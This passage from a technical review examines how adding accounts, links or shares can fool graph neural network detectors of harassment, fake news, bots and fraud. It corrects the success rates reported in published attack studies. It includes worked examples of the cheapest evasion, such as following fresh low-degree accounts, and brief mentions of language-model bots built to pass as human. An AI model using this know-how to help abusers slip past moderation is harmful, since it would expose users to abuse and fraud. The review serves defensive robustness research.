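The GCN's weighting, $1/\sqrt{d_v d_u}$ with $d$ as the degree plus one, favours neighbours with few links. Suppose that the abusive account's four old neighbours have 49 links each, and that a new neighbour is linked only to this account. The new neighbour gets $\sqrt{50/2} = 5$ times the weight of an old one. If the weights are rescaled to add up to one, this single new account counts as much as five equally weighted ones and lowers the score to 0.49. A popular account with 399 links has much less effect, so the abuser would have to follow 13 of those instead. In a GCN, the most influential neighbour an attacker can add is a new account with no other links.

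The account's own posts also lose weight as links accumulate. A GCN gives an account's own features a weight of $1/d_v$, which is 0.10 for an account with nine links. A neighbour whose only link is to that account gets $1/\sqrt{20}$, or 0.22, so a neighbour's posts can count more than twice as much as the account's own. GraphSAGE keeps a node's own representation separate from those of its neighbours, which may be one reason it resisted attack best of the four undefended models that Ngo and colleagues tested on high-homophily graphs.

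The weighting does make it harder to frame many people at once. A hostile account linked to 99 victims influences each one about a seventh as much as it would if it were linked to only one.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

In the worked example, a little algebra gives the cheapest successful attack. For a trained GNN, researchers write the search as a constrained optimisation problem. Let $G$ be the original graph with links $E$, $G'$ the altered graph with links $E'$, and $v$ the target, whose correct label is $y$. Then the attacker seeks

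$$\max_{G' \in \Phi(G)} \Big[ \max_{c \neq y} z_c(v, G'; \theta) - z_y(v, G'; \theta) \Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad |E' \,\triangle\, E| \le \Delta$$

$z_c$ is the model's score for label $c$, and $\theta$ is the set of numbers the model learned in training. The expression in square brackets is the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the correct label, so the attack succeeds when it is positive. $E' \triangle E$ is the set of links that the attacker added or removed, and $\Delta$ is the budget. $\Phi(G)$ contains only graphs that the attacker could produce. For an ordinary abuser, it would exclude any graph in which a link between two other users has changed.

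In evasion, $\theta$ stays fixed while the attacker tries different changes, but in poisoning every candidate change also changes $\theta$. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2023) writes poisoning as one optimisation inside another, because the attacker has to anticipate what the platform's training will produce.

Both versions are hard to solve exactly. In a graph the size of the Twitter retweet network, with about 100,000 users, there are roughly $8 \times 10^{22}$ ways to choose five new contacts for one account. Researchers therefore use shortcuts, such as making the single most damaging change at each step. A shortcut can miss the best attack, so a failed attack doesn't prove that a prediction is safe. Mujkanovic and colleagues explain that attacks give only an upper limit on robustness.

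### The first demonstrations

The first attacks on GNNs date from 2018, and most used citation networks, in which the nodes are scientific papers and the task is to predict each paper's topic. Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) introduced Nettack in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* and tested it on two citation networks and a network of 1,222 political blogs. In each run they chose 40 targets that their surrogate model classified correctly: ten with a wide margin, ten with a narrow one, and twenty at random. The attacker knew the whole graph, all the features and the training labels, but not the model under attack. The attacker could change links or words in the papers' abstracts, up to a total number of changes equal to the target's degree (its number of links) plus two.

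On the Cora-ML citation network, a GCN classified 90% of the targets correctly before the Nettack attack and 1% after it, even though the researchers retrained the model on the altered graph. Randomly linking the targets to nodes of other classes left 61% correct. Changes to words contributed to the GCN result, but changes to links alone could do similar damage. DeepWalk, which ignores text, went from classifying 82% of the targets correctly to 2%.

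Zügner and colleagues also tested an attacker who could manipulate five of the target's neighbours but not the target itself. The GCN still classified 67% of the Cora-ML targets and 86% of the blogs correctly. Since the five were already linked to the target, this mostly tests influence from two steps away, which exists but is much weaker, as in the worked example. The test doesn't measure the effect of new hostile accounts that link directly to a victim.

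Having many links does seem to protect a node when the attacker can make only a few changes. Ngo and colleagues used fixed budgets of one to five changes, and deliberately included the ten best-connected and ten least-connected nodes among their 50 targets. On the three high-homophily citation networks, undefended models misclassified only 5% to 28% of the high-degree targets under poisoning, while low-degree targets remained vulnerable. The Nettack results suggest almost no protection, since the share of nodes with more than 100 links that were classified correctly dropped from 100% to 5%. But Nettack's budget grew with the degree, so a node with 100 links faced 102 changes. Ngo and colleagues argue that earlier studies overstated the danger by testing too few well-connected nodes.

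Nettack made a GCN misclassify 30% of its targets on the Cora citation network by altering just one link per target. A much simpler method, which picks links using only degrees and features, reached 13%.

*Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) gave the attacker far less information. Its method, RL-S2V, receives only the label the detector assigns and learns by trial and error which changes work. When attacking node classifiers, it could delete only one link, within two steps of the target. The GCN's accuracy fell from 81.0% to 71.2% on Cora, and from 88.7% to 85.4% on a graph of one day's e-commerce transactions with almost 2.4 million nodes.

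The researchers also tried every permitted deletion, which gives the exact worst case for this budget. Accuracy would fall to 70.7% on Cora and 85.2% on the transaction graph, so RL-S2V had found nearly all the successful attacks. About one in eight of the correct classifications on Cora depended on a single link, compared with about one in 26 on the transaction graph. The transaction graph figure is probably more relevant to a platform, though fraud and harassment data may differ.

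The third early attack, Metattack, was designed to lower a classifier's overall accuracy instead of changing one verdict. Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, changed 5% of the links before training (about 400 on Cora-ML). The GCN's error rate on Cora-ML rose from 16.6% to 24.5%. On Citeseer, another citation network, it rose from 28.5% to 34.6%, which was worse than the error rate of a simple model that ignored links. About 80% of the changes were additions, and most of these joined papers on different topics, as the homophily argument would suggest.

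Metattack did its damage through training. When Zügner and Günnemann altered a quarter of the links, the accuracy of a model already trained on clean data fell only from 85% to 83%. A model trained on the altered graph was right only about half the time, even when tested on the original graph. A platform would therefore be at risk when it retrains on recent data.

### How much access the attackers had

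Nettack and Metattack had advantages that most abusers lack. Both used all the features and training labels, and Metattack could rewire links between any two papers. But Nettack still did significant damage when it had access to only the 10% of the graph nearest to the target, as long as it could change the target's own links. When it could change only the target's neighbours, it needed access to about 75% of the graph.

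Large graphs are also harder to attack with these methods, but size alone isn't a defence. On a citation network of 169,343 papers, only three of the seven methods Ngo and colleagues tested finished within the 120-hour limit. One of these made a GCN misclassify 37% of its targets with one changed link and 59% with five.

Xu, Lanier and colleagues (2024), in *Attacks on Node Attributes in Graph Neural Networks*, doubt that structural attacks are realistic on social platforms. They argue that users control their own features, while links and nodes are hard or impossible to change without access to the model builder's data. This is a fair criticism of experiments that rewire other people's connections, but it is much less convincing for follows, replies and new accounts, which any user can add. According to the survey *Graph Reinforcement Learning for Combinatorial Optimization* (2024), Sun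 and colleagues argued in 2020 that adding forged accounts is more realistic than modifying existing links. An attack on a harassment detector would probably be closer to adding forged accounts than to Metattack.

### Whether the altered graph keeps its true label

All these results come from counting a changed prediction as an error, which assumes the correct answer stayed the same. That is easy to check for an image with a few altered pixels, but not for a node with new neighbours. Dai and colleagues recognised this problem in 2018. Allowing two link deletions would have cut accuracy to 60% or lower, but they allowed only one because the typical node had so few links that losing two might change its true label.

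Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, measured how often this happens. They generated artificial graphs of 1,000 nodes in two classes, with about four links per node and more links within classes than between them. Because they knew the process that produced the graphs, they could calculate the most probable class of any node given its features and links. Always choosing that class gives the highest average accuracy any classifier can reach. They then linked nodes to members of the other class and checked how often the most probable class changed.

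| Accuracy from features alone | Accuracy with links as well | Class changes after 1 added link | After 2 | After 4 | After degree + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1% | 25.7% | 66.6% | 99.4% |
| 92.6% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 6.2% | 25.7% | 51.7% |
| 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 3.4% | 9.1% |

The last column uses Nettack's budget, which was enough to change the most probable class of nearly every node when features were weak and links mattered a lot. If real citation networks behave similarly, many of Nettack's successes may be cases where a perfect classifier would also have changed its prediction. This objection is much weaker for budgets of one or two links, and weaker still where features are informative.

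Gosch and colleagues also found the opposite error, over-robustness, in which a model's prediction stays the same after the most probable class has changed. When features were weak, over-robustness made up as much as 30% of a GCN's measured robustness, depending on the attack. A high robustness score can therefore partly reflect a model's failure to respond to good evidence. Correcting for over-robustness affects the models' scores more than their ranking, which stayed the same under strong attacks.

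The objection applies differently to harassment. In the artificial graphs, the "true" class after an attack is the best guess from the evidence, and false links make that evidence worse. But whether a user is hateful depends mainly on what the user has done. Annotators of the Twitter data judged users by reading their profiles, and following five gardening accounts would not change a history of slurs. If those follows get an abusive account past a detector, the new verdict is wrong, even if a perfect classifier with the same inputs would have made the same mistake. The objection does help in choosing a remedy. A better model can fix an error that a perfect classifier would avoid, but for other errors the platform needs evidence that the abuser can't forge, such as login data.

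Sometimes, though, a hateful user really does find new contacts. Suppose the account at 0.6 stops interacting with its old circle and its toxicity falls to 0.3. As long as its four old neighbours still count, it scores 0.55, and the detector keeps flagging it. Five new friends at 0.05 would lower the score to 0.34, which is the right result. But the formula treats these friends the same as five strangers whom an unreformed abuser followed to escape detection. A detector that ignores new links will resist manipulation, but it will also keep penalizing people for former contacts. Old links can also make an account look harmless when it no longer is, as when an attacker takes over a harmless person's social media account, a case Gosch and colleagues mention.

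In some kinds of abuse, a new link is part of the offence. Whether someone joined a pile-on depends on whom they contacted and when, so adding a hostile reply changes what the sender did as well as the graph. An experiment that adds such replies but keeps the sender's label fixed would count a correct change of verdict as a successful attack. The recipient's label should stay the same, so a detector that flags the recipient because of these replies has made a mistake.

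## Experiments against classifiers of posts

Most experiments with structural attacks on classifiers of posts concern fake news. They test whether changing who shares a harmful post can make the classifier label it harmless, which moderators of toxic posts also need to know. Fake news is convenient for these tests because new sharers don't make a false story true, so changing the graph rarely changes the correct label.

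### An attack that only adds shares

*Attacking Fake News Detectors via Manipulating News Social Engagement* (Wang, Dou and colleagues, 2023) uses two graphs built from Twitter data about stories that the fact-checking sites Politifact and Gossipcop had rated. The nodes are users and news posts, and each edge connects a user to a post they shared. The Politifact graph has 276,277 users and 581 posts, and the Gossipcop graph has 565,660 users and 10,333 posts. A GCN, a GAT and a GraphSAGE model each classified the posts as fake or real.

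The attacker could make the accounts it controlled share more posts, but could not delete shares or edit posts. This was an evasion attack, since the detectors had trained on clean data. The attacker knew the detector's design and the whole graph, including the labels, but not the detector's learned weights. To choose which shares to add, the attacker learned by trial and error which ones misled a surrogate model of the same design.

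The controlled accounts were real users from the data, whom the researchers chose to represent three kinds of hired or automated account:

| Account type | Users who represent it | Number, Politifact | Number, Gossipcop | New shares each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bots | Had shared one post | 100 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Cyborgs (people who partly automate their accounts) | Had shared more than 10 posts | 50 | 500 | 3 |
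| Paid crowd workers | Had shared more than 20 posts, all of them real news | 20 | 100 | 5 |

On Politifact this allows 350 new shares, equal to about 0.03% of the shares already in the graph. That is very few links, but the accounts are harder to get. A lone harasser is unlikely to have twenty accounts with long records of sharing only real news, though an organised campaign might buy them.

The main tests used an indirect attack, in which accounts that have already shared the target go on to share real news. The target's own links stay the same, but its sharers now look more respectable. (It is unclear how the crowd workers could do this for a fake target, since they had never shared any fake news.)

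### Correcting the success rates

The reported success rate counts every target misclassified after the attack, so it includes the clean error. Let $s$ be the success rate and $e$ the clean error. If the attack never fixes an existing mistake, the share of correct verdicts that it reverses is

$$\frac{s-e}{1-e}$$

The last column below applies this formula to the results for fake posts, using each detector's overall clean error.

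| Dataset and detector | Overall clean error | Misclassified after random shares | Misclassified after the attack | Correct verdicts reversed (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politifact, GCN | 13% | 45% | 92% | 91% |
| Politifact, GAT | 14% | 14% | 33% | 22% |
| Politifact, GraphSAGE | 20% | 13% | 28% | 10% |
| Gossipcop, GCN | 17% | 28% | 64% | 57% |
| Gossipcop, GAT | 16% | 6% | 21% | 6% |
| Gossipcop, GraphSAGE | 12% | 25% | 36% | 27% |

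On Politifact, the correction barely changes the GCN's result but makes the attack look much weaker against the GAT and GraphSAGE. Random shares seem to have had little or no effect on those two detectors there.

These estimates are rough because the study reports accuracy only for fake and real posts combined, which evidently had different error rates. On Gossipcop, the GAT misclassified 6% of fake posts after random shares, well below its overall clean error rate of 16%. If its clean error rate on fake posts was also about 6%, the attack reversed 16% of its correct classifications rather than the estimated 6%.

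The main result for the GAT on Politifact, a 33% success rate, may cover only fake posts that the detector had scored close to its decision threshold. Wang and colleagues report that the attack succeeded on 33% of fake posts scored between 0.5 and 0.7, and on 18% of the rest. If the main result is the first of these figures, the GAT had classified all of those posts correctly before the attack, so the figure needs no correction, but it describes only the easiest targets.

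The Politifact test had 62 targets, so a difference of a few percentage points can represent only two or three posts. The paper also does not describe a detector trained separately from the surrogates. If the researchers measured success on the surrogates, the rates may overstate how well the attack would work against a detector whose weights the attacker does not have.

The paper's percentage improvements are best ignored because they are calculated inconsistently. It reports that the learned attack improved on random shares by 57.6% against the GAT on Politifact and by 250% on Gossipcop, but the first figure divides the gain by the final rate and the second divides it by the random rate. Calculated like the second, the Politifact improvement would be 136%.

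### Which accounts and posts matter

The 100 bots, cheap accounts with almost no history, reached a success rate of 82% on their own against the GCN on Politifact, close to the 92% for all three account types together. They reached only 17% against the GAT and 16% against GraphSAGE, about the same as those models' error rates without an attack. When each account type had the same budget, crowd workers were the most effective against all three detectors.

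Wang and colleagues also attacked fake posts grouped by degree, the number of users who had shared each post. They used ten crowd workers on Politifact and fifty on Gossipcop.

| Sharers before the attack | Politifact: GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE | Gossipcop: GCN | GAT | GraphSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 30% | 16% | 21% | 22% | 14% | 25% |
| 10 to 99 | 15% | 14% | 11% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
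| 100 or more | 6% | 3% | 3% | 2% | 2% | 5% |

Averaging would produce this pattern, but the effect is probably smaller than the table suggests. After the attack, the detectors misclassified only 2% to 6% of the most widely shared posts, far below their overall clean error. They must have been unusually accurate on these posts before the attack, and so less accurate on some of the others. Without the clean error for each group, readers cannot tell how much of the difference the attack caused.

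In a direct attack, the controlled accounts share the target post. On posts with fewer than ten sharers, direct attacks worked better than indirect ones against the GAT but worse against the GCN and GraphSAGE. A platform that watches only for suspicious new shares of a harmful post could therefore miss an effective indirect attack. Wang and colleagues recommend monitoring what a post's sharers do elsewhere, including sharers who look respectable.

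The same method can make a detector flag a real post as fake, which is analogous to flagging a harmless post as toxic. On Gossipcop, the GCN misclassified 89% of real posts after the attack, compared with 22% after random shares. On Politifact, the learned attack did no better than random shares (31% compared with 33%).

### When the attacker does not know the graph

Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows what the detector treats as a node and a link. *A General Black-box Adversarial Attack on Graph-based Fake News Detectors* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. The attacker adds ordinary sharing records, and each detector then builds its own graph from them. Some detectors used the same user–post graph as before. Another linked posts that had sharers in common. The rest used the tree of shares spreading from each story, and represented each share by either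 its author's past posts or its own text.

The attacker trained surrogates on two of these graph types, using the same labelled posts as the detectors. The attacker could add as many shares to a story as it already had sharers, which is a generous budget. The study reports the detectors' errors on fake posts before any attack, so the correction is more reliable here.

| Detector | Politifact: before | After | Correct verdicts reversed | Gossipcop: before | After | Correct verdicts reversed |
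|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User–post graph, GCN | 20% | 100% | 100% | 2% | 57% | 56% |
| User–post graph, GraphSAGE | 27% | 85% | 79% | 10% | 92% | 91% |
| User–post graph, GAT | 21% | 70% | 62% | 4% | 23% | 20% |
| Post–post graph, GCN | 18% | 92% | 90% | 7% | 78% | 76% |
| Tree with authors' past posts, GCN | 26% | 98% | 97% | 2% | 85% | 85% |
| Tree with authors' past posts, GraphSAGE | 26% | 96% | 95% | 2% | 68% | 67% |
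| Tree with authors' past posts, GAT | 27% | 48% | 29% | 2% | 75% | 74% |
| Tree with the text of shares, two-way GCN | 21% | 91% | 89% | 4% | 63% | 61% |

Keeping the graph's design secret gave these detectors little protection. Wang and colleagues had set aside sharing trees as infeasible to attack because an attacker would need many accounts to share the target. Zhu and colleagues' attacker had many accounts when a story was popular, but attacks still succeeded less often as the number of sharers rose, even though the budget rose too. The earlier degree results also suggested that popular posts are harder to flip, but this is better evidence because those results came from a fixed set of accounts.

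Secrecy did help against a narrower attack. Zhu and colleagues ran SGA, an older general attack on node classifiers, on the user–post graph alone. With SGA's added shares, the two-way GCN misclassified only 8% of fake Gossipcop posts, compared with 63% under the new attack. The comparison favors the new attack, however, because SGA's added shares had no text, and this detector classifies stories partly by the text of their shares.

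In a separate test on Politifact, the two-way GCN misclassified 12% of posts before the attack, 14% after the attacker added empty posts, and 20% after the attacker added posts with randomly copied text. When the attacker chose which existing text to copy, the GCN misclassified 91%. For this kind of detector, the content of the new posts matters far more than their number. The manipulation is still structural because the story itself doesn't change, but the attacker also needs some skill in choosing text.

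Language models make suitable text easy to produce. In *SINCon*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe attackers who use these models to write replies that are meant to mislead detectors that classify a post by its reply tree. They propose training the detector so that replies influence it more equally, which makes it harder for an attacker to find the most influential ones.

### The same attack with different results

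Later researchers re-ran Wang and colleagues' attack, providing a rare check on how stable such results are. *Robustness Evaluation of Graph-based News Detection Using Network Structural Information* (Zeng, Peng and Li, 2025) used the original budgets. Zhu and colleagues set their own budgets, which were larger for popular posts. The table shows the share of fake posts that each detector misclassified after the attack.

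| Dataset and detector | Wang and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues | Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politifact, GCN | 92% | 97% | 21% |
| Politifact, GAT | 33% | 43% | 30% |
| Politifact, GraphSAGE | 28% | 56% | 35% |
| Gossipcop, GCN | 64% | 63% | 78% |
| Gossipcop, GAT | 21% | 21% | 80% |
| Gossipcop, GraphSAGE | 36% | 31% | 13% |

The GCN on Politifact was the most fragile of these three detectors in the original study but the least fragile in the 2025 re-run, where 21% is barely above its overall clean error of 18%. The GAT on Gossipcop changed just as much in the other direction. The datasets and model names are the same, so the differences probably come from how each team trained its detectors and implemented the attack. Clean accuracy doesn't explain them, since Zeng and colleagues' GAT was more accurate on Gossipcop than the original (93% against 84%) but much easier to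 fool.

A platform therefore can't use these studies to choose a robust design or to estimate an attack's success rate against its own detector. The GAT's apparent resistance in the first two columns may also depend on the attack. In *Efficient attack model targeting GNN-based rumor detectors*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) injected invented accounts instead of using existing ones, and the GAT misclassified 92% of fake posts on both datasets. However, a neural network generated these accounts' features, and Zhu and colleagues object that such features may be impossible to turn back into a real profile.

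### A wider attack, and what retraining gained

Zeng and colleagues designed their own attack around communities, groups of accounts and posts that interact closely. Accounts under the attacker's control could share the target post or other real or fake posts in its community. The attacker didn't know the detector's weights, but learned from how it classified the target and related fake posts. This feedback would be harder to get on a live platform, where users usually learn how a post was classified only if the platform labels, hides or removes it.

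On all five detectors the researchers tested, this attack did better than the re-run of Wang and colleagues' attack. It caused the detectors to misclassify 28% to 41% of fake Politifact posts, up from overall error rates of 15% to 19% without the attack. For fake Gossipcop posts, the share misclassified ranged from 21% for GraphSAGE to 90% for the GAT. The attack's success also depended less on a post's popularity. Against GraphSAGE on Politifact, it succeeded on 44% of fake posts with fewer than ten sharers and 35% of those with a hundred or more.

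The researchers then retrained the detectors on graphs that included their attack's manipulations, a form of adversarial training. They report that this made detection 41.54% more robust on average. This figure measures how much less the attacks lowered the predicted probability that a fake post was fake, not a gain in accuracy.

After retraining, the GAT gave fake Gossipcop posts an average probability of being fake of 93% without an attack and 56% under the researchers' own attack. With an average so close to the 50% threshold, many fake posts could still be classified as real, and the paper doesn't report how many were. The retraining used manipulations of the same target posts that appeared in the test, so the result doesn't show that the detector would resist an attack on a post it had never seen.

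### From fake news to toxic posts

Researchers use the same models to detect abuse, so it is quite likely that a toxic post could evade a similar detector without any change to its wording, if suitable accounts shared it or changed what else they shared. The likelihood depends on how much the detector relies on data about sharers. Most of these studies represented text with GloVe, a 2014 method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers. A modern text model may classify an open slur with such high confidence that no plausible set of sharers would change the classification. The fake news results are a better guide to coded abuse, where the text is ambiguous.

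Most toxic comments also attract few shares. If the degree results apply to them, these comments would be among the easiest to manipulate, though such sparse sharing data would be of little use to a detector.

The Politifact and Gossipcop datasets are a weak test of whether graphs are useful. Karn and Jensen (2025), in *The Impact of Data Characteristics on GNN Evaluation for Detecting Fake News*, found that over 75% of nodes in the datasets' sharing trees were one step from the story. On Gossipcop, a simple neural network that ignored the links was right 90.8% of the time, compared with 91.2% for a GCN and 91.7% for GraphSAGE. Accuracy stayed above 90% even when the researchers rewired the links at random.

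This is compatible with the attack results. The simple network ignores how a story spread, but it still averages the features of everyone in the tree. Added accounts change that average too, so removing message passing would not necessarily remove the weakness. Karn and Jensen did not test Wang and colleagues' user–post graphs, which have a different structure.

Replacing the GNN with a language model doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In *CogniDir* (2025), malicious comments cut the F1 score of the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-32B from 83 to 28 on a dataset from the Chinese site Weibo. That model is well behind the best of late 2026, but any detector that uses other people's comments gives those people some influence over its output.

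None of these attacks took place on a live platform. The main datasets describe Twitter before 2020, and each graph is a snapshot in which only the attacker acts. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model how genuine users behave during an attack. On a real network, sharing an abusive post more widely would also show it to more people who might report it. A real platform could also limit new accounts, detect that they share a login address, or suspend them during the attack. It could classify a post before the attacker's shares arrive, or check it again weeks later.

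The studies also test one detector at a time. Zhu and colleagues report a separate success rate for each of their eight detectors, so readers can't tell how often the same added shares would fool several at once. A platform that combines a graph classifier with a text classifier and user reports might still catch a post that the graph classifier misses. But if posts that the graph classifier labels harmless can skip human review, fooling that one detector may be enough.

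## Experiments against classifiers of accounts

A moderator can delete an abusive post, but stopping a repeat abuser requires acting on the account. There is no known attack experiment on a detector of hateful users, so the nearest evidence comes from experiments on detectors of bots and organised fraud. As with fake news, adding links doesn't change an account's correct label.

### One new account and one new link

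The smallest possible node injection adds one account and one link. In *My Brother Helps Me*, Wang and colleagues used this kind of injection to hide bots on Twitter. The attacker knew the social network but not the detector, so they trained a relational GCN, which has separate weights for different kinds of link, as a surrogate. The new account could link to the target bot or to one of the target's neighbours.

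The researchers attacked four detectors: an ordinary GCN, a relational GCN that differed from the surrogate, and HGT and Simple-HGN, two other models for graphs with several kinds of link. They used Cresci-15 and five samples of about 50,000 accounts each from TwiBot-22.

| Detector | Cresci-15: target passed as human | Cresci-15: new account flagged | TwiBot-22: target passed as human | TwiBot-22: new account flagged |
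|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 95.7% | 0% | 94.0% | 2.7% |
| HGT | 94.8% | 0.1% | 89.4% | 5.4% |
| Simple-HGN | 95.7% | 0% | 74.9% | 7.4% |
| Relational GCN | 95.7% | 0.1% | 73.7% | 12.9% |

At face value, adding one account hides a bot at least 73% of the time. But the success rates include any bots that the detectors had already missed, and the researchers don't report the detectors' error rate before the attack.

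On TwiBot-22, this could account for much of the result. The success rate against Simple-HGN and the relational GCN stayed between 73% and 76% when the researchers chose the link at random, and also when they gave the new account a copy of the target's own representation. Either almost any new neighbour changes the classification, or these two detectors were already missing about three quarters of the bots. Detectors tend to perform poorly on this dataset. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (Bu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists F1 scores of 57 for a GCN and 46 for Simple-HGN.

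The attack probably had a large effect on Cresci-15, because GNNs usually classify that dataset almost perfectly. Bu and colleagues report 98% accuracy for a GCN. If the detectors in the attack experiment were similarly accurate, they missed few bots before the attack.

Whether the new account stayed hidden depended on the surrogate. When the researchers replaced the relational GCN with an ordinary one on TwiBot-22, the detectors flagged between 67% and 80% of the new accounts. The new account was also less realistic than the budget suggests. It had no text, and its profile could show that it followed thousands of accounts even though the graph gained only one link. On a live platform, the number of accounts followed would have to match the links in the graph.

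### Two hundred accounts working together

In *ROBCTRL*, Yang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker 200 accounts: 100 simple bots, 50 partly automated accounts, and 50 that a generative model produced by slightly altering real users' data. The attacker knew everyone's posts, profiles and friendships, as well as some of the labels, but didn't know the detector. The attacker could only add links from the controlled accounts to the targets, and used a GCN surrogate to decide which links to add.

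The link budget was about 9,100 on TwiBot-20, 9,300 on MGTAB-Large and 2,100 on Cresci-15. TwiBot-20 and MGTAB-Large are large bot-detection datasets in which most accounts have no label. The table shows each detector's accuracy before and after the attack. AirGNN, APPNP and SGC are also variants of message passing.

| Detector | TwiBot-20 | MGTAB-Large | Cresci-15, one run | Cresci-15, repeated runs |
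|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 79% → 72% | 83% → 71% | 92% → 63% | 92% → 74% |
| GAT | 86% → 54% | 83% → 72% | 92% → 48% | 91% → 78% |
| GraphSAGE | 85% → 84% | 86% → 85% | 95% → 57% | 94% → 80% |
| AirGNN | 73% → 55% | 82% → 72% | 94% → 45% | 94% → 77% |
| APPNP | 76% → 65% | 84% → 72% | 95% → 49% | 94% → 80% |
| SGC | 78% → 69% | 82% → 72% | 92% → 53% | 92% → 81% |

Accuracy combines missed bots with wrongly flagged humans, so these figures don't measure how many bots escaped. On MGTAB-Large, 73% of the labelled accounts are human. If the test accounts had the same mix, a detector that never flagged anyone would score about 73%. Five of the six detectors fell 10 to 12 points to 71% or 72%, so they could have almost stopped catching bots. On TwiBot-20, where 56% of the labelled accounts are bots, the GAT's 54% could reflect either kind of error.

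The last two columns differ a lot. On Cresci-15, the GAT lost 44 points in the single run but only 13 in the repeated runs. The results also differ on MGTAB, a dense graph of about 10,000 accounts and 1.7 million links. Five of the six detectors lost less than three points in the single run, but five of the six lost at least ten in the repeated runs. Yang and colleagues attribute the small losses in the single run to the false links being such a small share of the total. The GAT and AirGNN also started that run at 73% and 72% accuracy, no better than a detector that flags nobody, so the attack had very little accuracy to take away. The study is therefore weak evidence that a dense network protects a detector.

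GraphSAGE resisted the attack on both large graphs. Yang and colleagues credit its sampling of neighbours, which discards some of the false links. But sampling discards genuine links at the same rate, so on average the share of false links stays the same. GraphSAGE's separate handling of an account's own features may also explain the result. On Cresci-15, however, GraphSAGE lost 15 points in the repeated runs.

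The attacker's choice of links mattered more than their number. On TwiBot-20, adding links at random lowered no detector's accuracy by more than two points. The sophistication of the accounts mattered less for some detectors, since the 100 simple bots alone reduced the GAT's accuracy from 86% to 60%.

The false links also changed the targets' surroundings far more than the graph as a whole. The link budget equals 4% of the links in TwiBot-20, but every false link ends at a target, and the average account in that dataset has only about two links.

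### Groups that hide several items at once

Organised abusers may want to protect a whole set of accounts or posts from detection. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (Choi, Kim and Whang, 2025) presents MonTi, an attack designed to do this. The study's nodes are news articles, Yelp reviews and insurance claims rather than accounts, but it still measures what a coordinated group can do.

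The researchers grouped fake articles that the same user had tweeted, and fake reviews that had the same author or covered the same product in the same month. Experts at an insurance company grouped the fraudulent claims. The attacker knew the graph and some of the labels, trained a GCN surrogate, and added nodes with invented features to the input of an already trained detector.

On average, a group could add 52 nodes and 2,356 links to the news graph to hide about 12 articles. The averages were 25 nodes and 2,120 links to hide about five reviews, and 19 nodes and 130 links to hide five or six claims.

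Three of the detectors were designed to detect fraud, where offenders deliberately connect to honest users. CARE-GNN and PC-GNN select which of a node's neighbours to use, partly by how similar they are to the node. GAGA groups neighbours by known label and distance, and summarizes each group separately. The last column below corrects for clean error in the same way as in the news-post experiments.

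| Dataset and detector | Frauds missed before | Frauds missed after | Correct verdicts reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, CARE-GNN | 48% | 88% | 78% |
| News, PC-GNN | 56% | 89% | 76% |
| News, GAGA | 22% | 41% | 25% |
| Reviews, CARE-GNN | 30% | 56% | 37% |
| Reviews, PC-GNN | 59% | 94% | 86% |
| Reviews, GAGA | 28% | 30% | 2% |
| Claims, CARE-GNN | 16% | 19% | 3% |
| Claims, PC-GNN | 16% | 20% | 4% |
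| Claims, GAGA | 16% | 27% | 14% |

GAGA was the most robust of the three on news and reviews but the least robust on insurance claims, so the results don't show that any one design is safe. Choi and colleagues suggest that claims were harder to hide because the features of a claim take only fixed values, which limits what an attacker can invent. The much smaller link budget may also have made claims harder to hide.

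The attack barely affected anything else in the graph. CARE-GNN misclassified 18.7% of the other news articles before and after the attack. A platform that monitored only overall accuracy could miss an attack like this.

#### Why the detectors missed so many frauds to begin with

A detector that misses half of all frauds before any attack would be a poor choice for a platform. The miss rate is this high partly because of how the researchers counted. They weighted each group by its size, and an article could belong to several groups if several users had tweeted it. The average fake article in the test appears in roughly seven groups, so widely shared articles count many times. The detectors also did worst on the largest groups, which carried the most weight.

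CARE-GNN and PC-GNN were also weak detectors of fake news in general. Their AUCs on the news graph were 86 and 78, compared with 95 for an ordinary GAT. The GAT missed only 11% of the frauds, but this rose to 94% when the attacker's surrogate was also a GAT.

A third likely cause is that the experiment treated all links as the same kind. In the review graph, a link can mean that two reviews have the same author, the same product and star rating, or the same product and month. GAGA is designed to use such distinctions.

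This simplification also makes the attack easier, because MonTi could choose its links freely within the budget. A real user who posts a new review gets whatever links those rules produce. In the news graph, two articles are linked only if several users tweeted both, so a single new link would take several accounts. MonTi's 52 new nodes therefore can't be read as 52 new accounts.

Some of the invented features may also not match any article that a person could write. When the researchers instead copied features from randomly chosen real nodes, CARE-GNN and PC-GNN still missed 78% of the frauds, but GAGA missed only 26%, close to its error of 22% without an attack. The attack on GAGA evidently depended on the invented features.

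#### The effect of group size

Choi and colleagues also divided the news groups by size, measured as the number of articles to be hidden plus their direct neighbours. The table shows the estimated share of correct verdicts that the attack reversed.

| Articles in and around the group | CARE-GNN | PC-GNN | GAGA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 20% | 16% | 14% |
| 11 to 1,000 | 66% | 67% | 19% |
| More than 1,000 | 97% | 95% | 39% |

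Large groups were much easier to hide than small ones, whereas in the fake news experiments the most widely shared posts were the hardest to flip. The difference probably comes from the budget, which grew with the size of the group. Under the study's formula, a group in the first row could add only one node, with at most nine links, while a group in the last row could add at least 50 nodes. The results don't show whether a large group would still be easier to hide if it could add only one node.

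### Whole networks that look human

The attackers described so far added accounts to an existing network. *Beyond Individual Mimicry* examines an operator who builds an entire network of bots that run on language models. Such bots can write like people, but in earlier simulations they formed unnatural networks, with many isolated accounts and a few hubs. Bu and colleagues developed GraphMind, which trains the bots on real Twitter data to choose whom to follow and to treat close contacts differently from distant ones.

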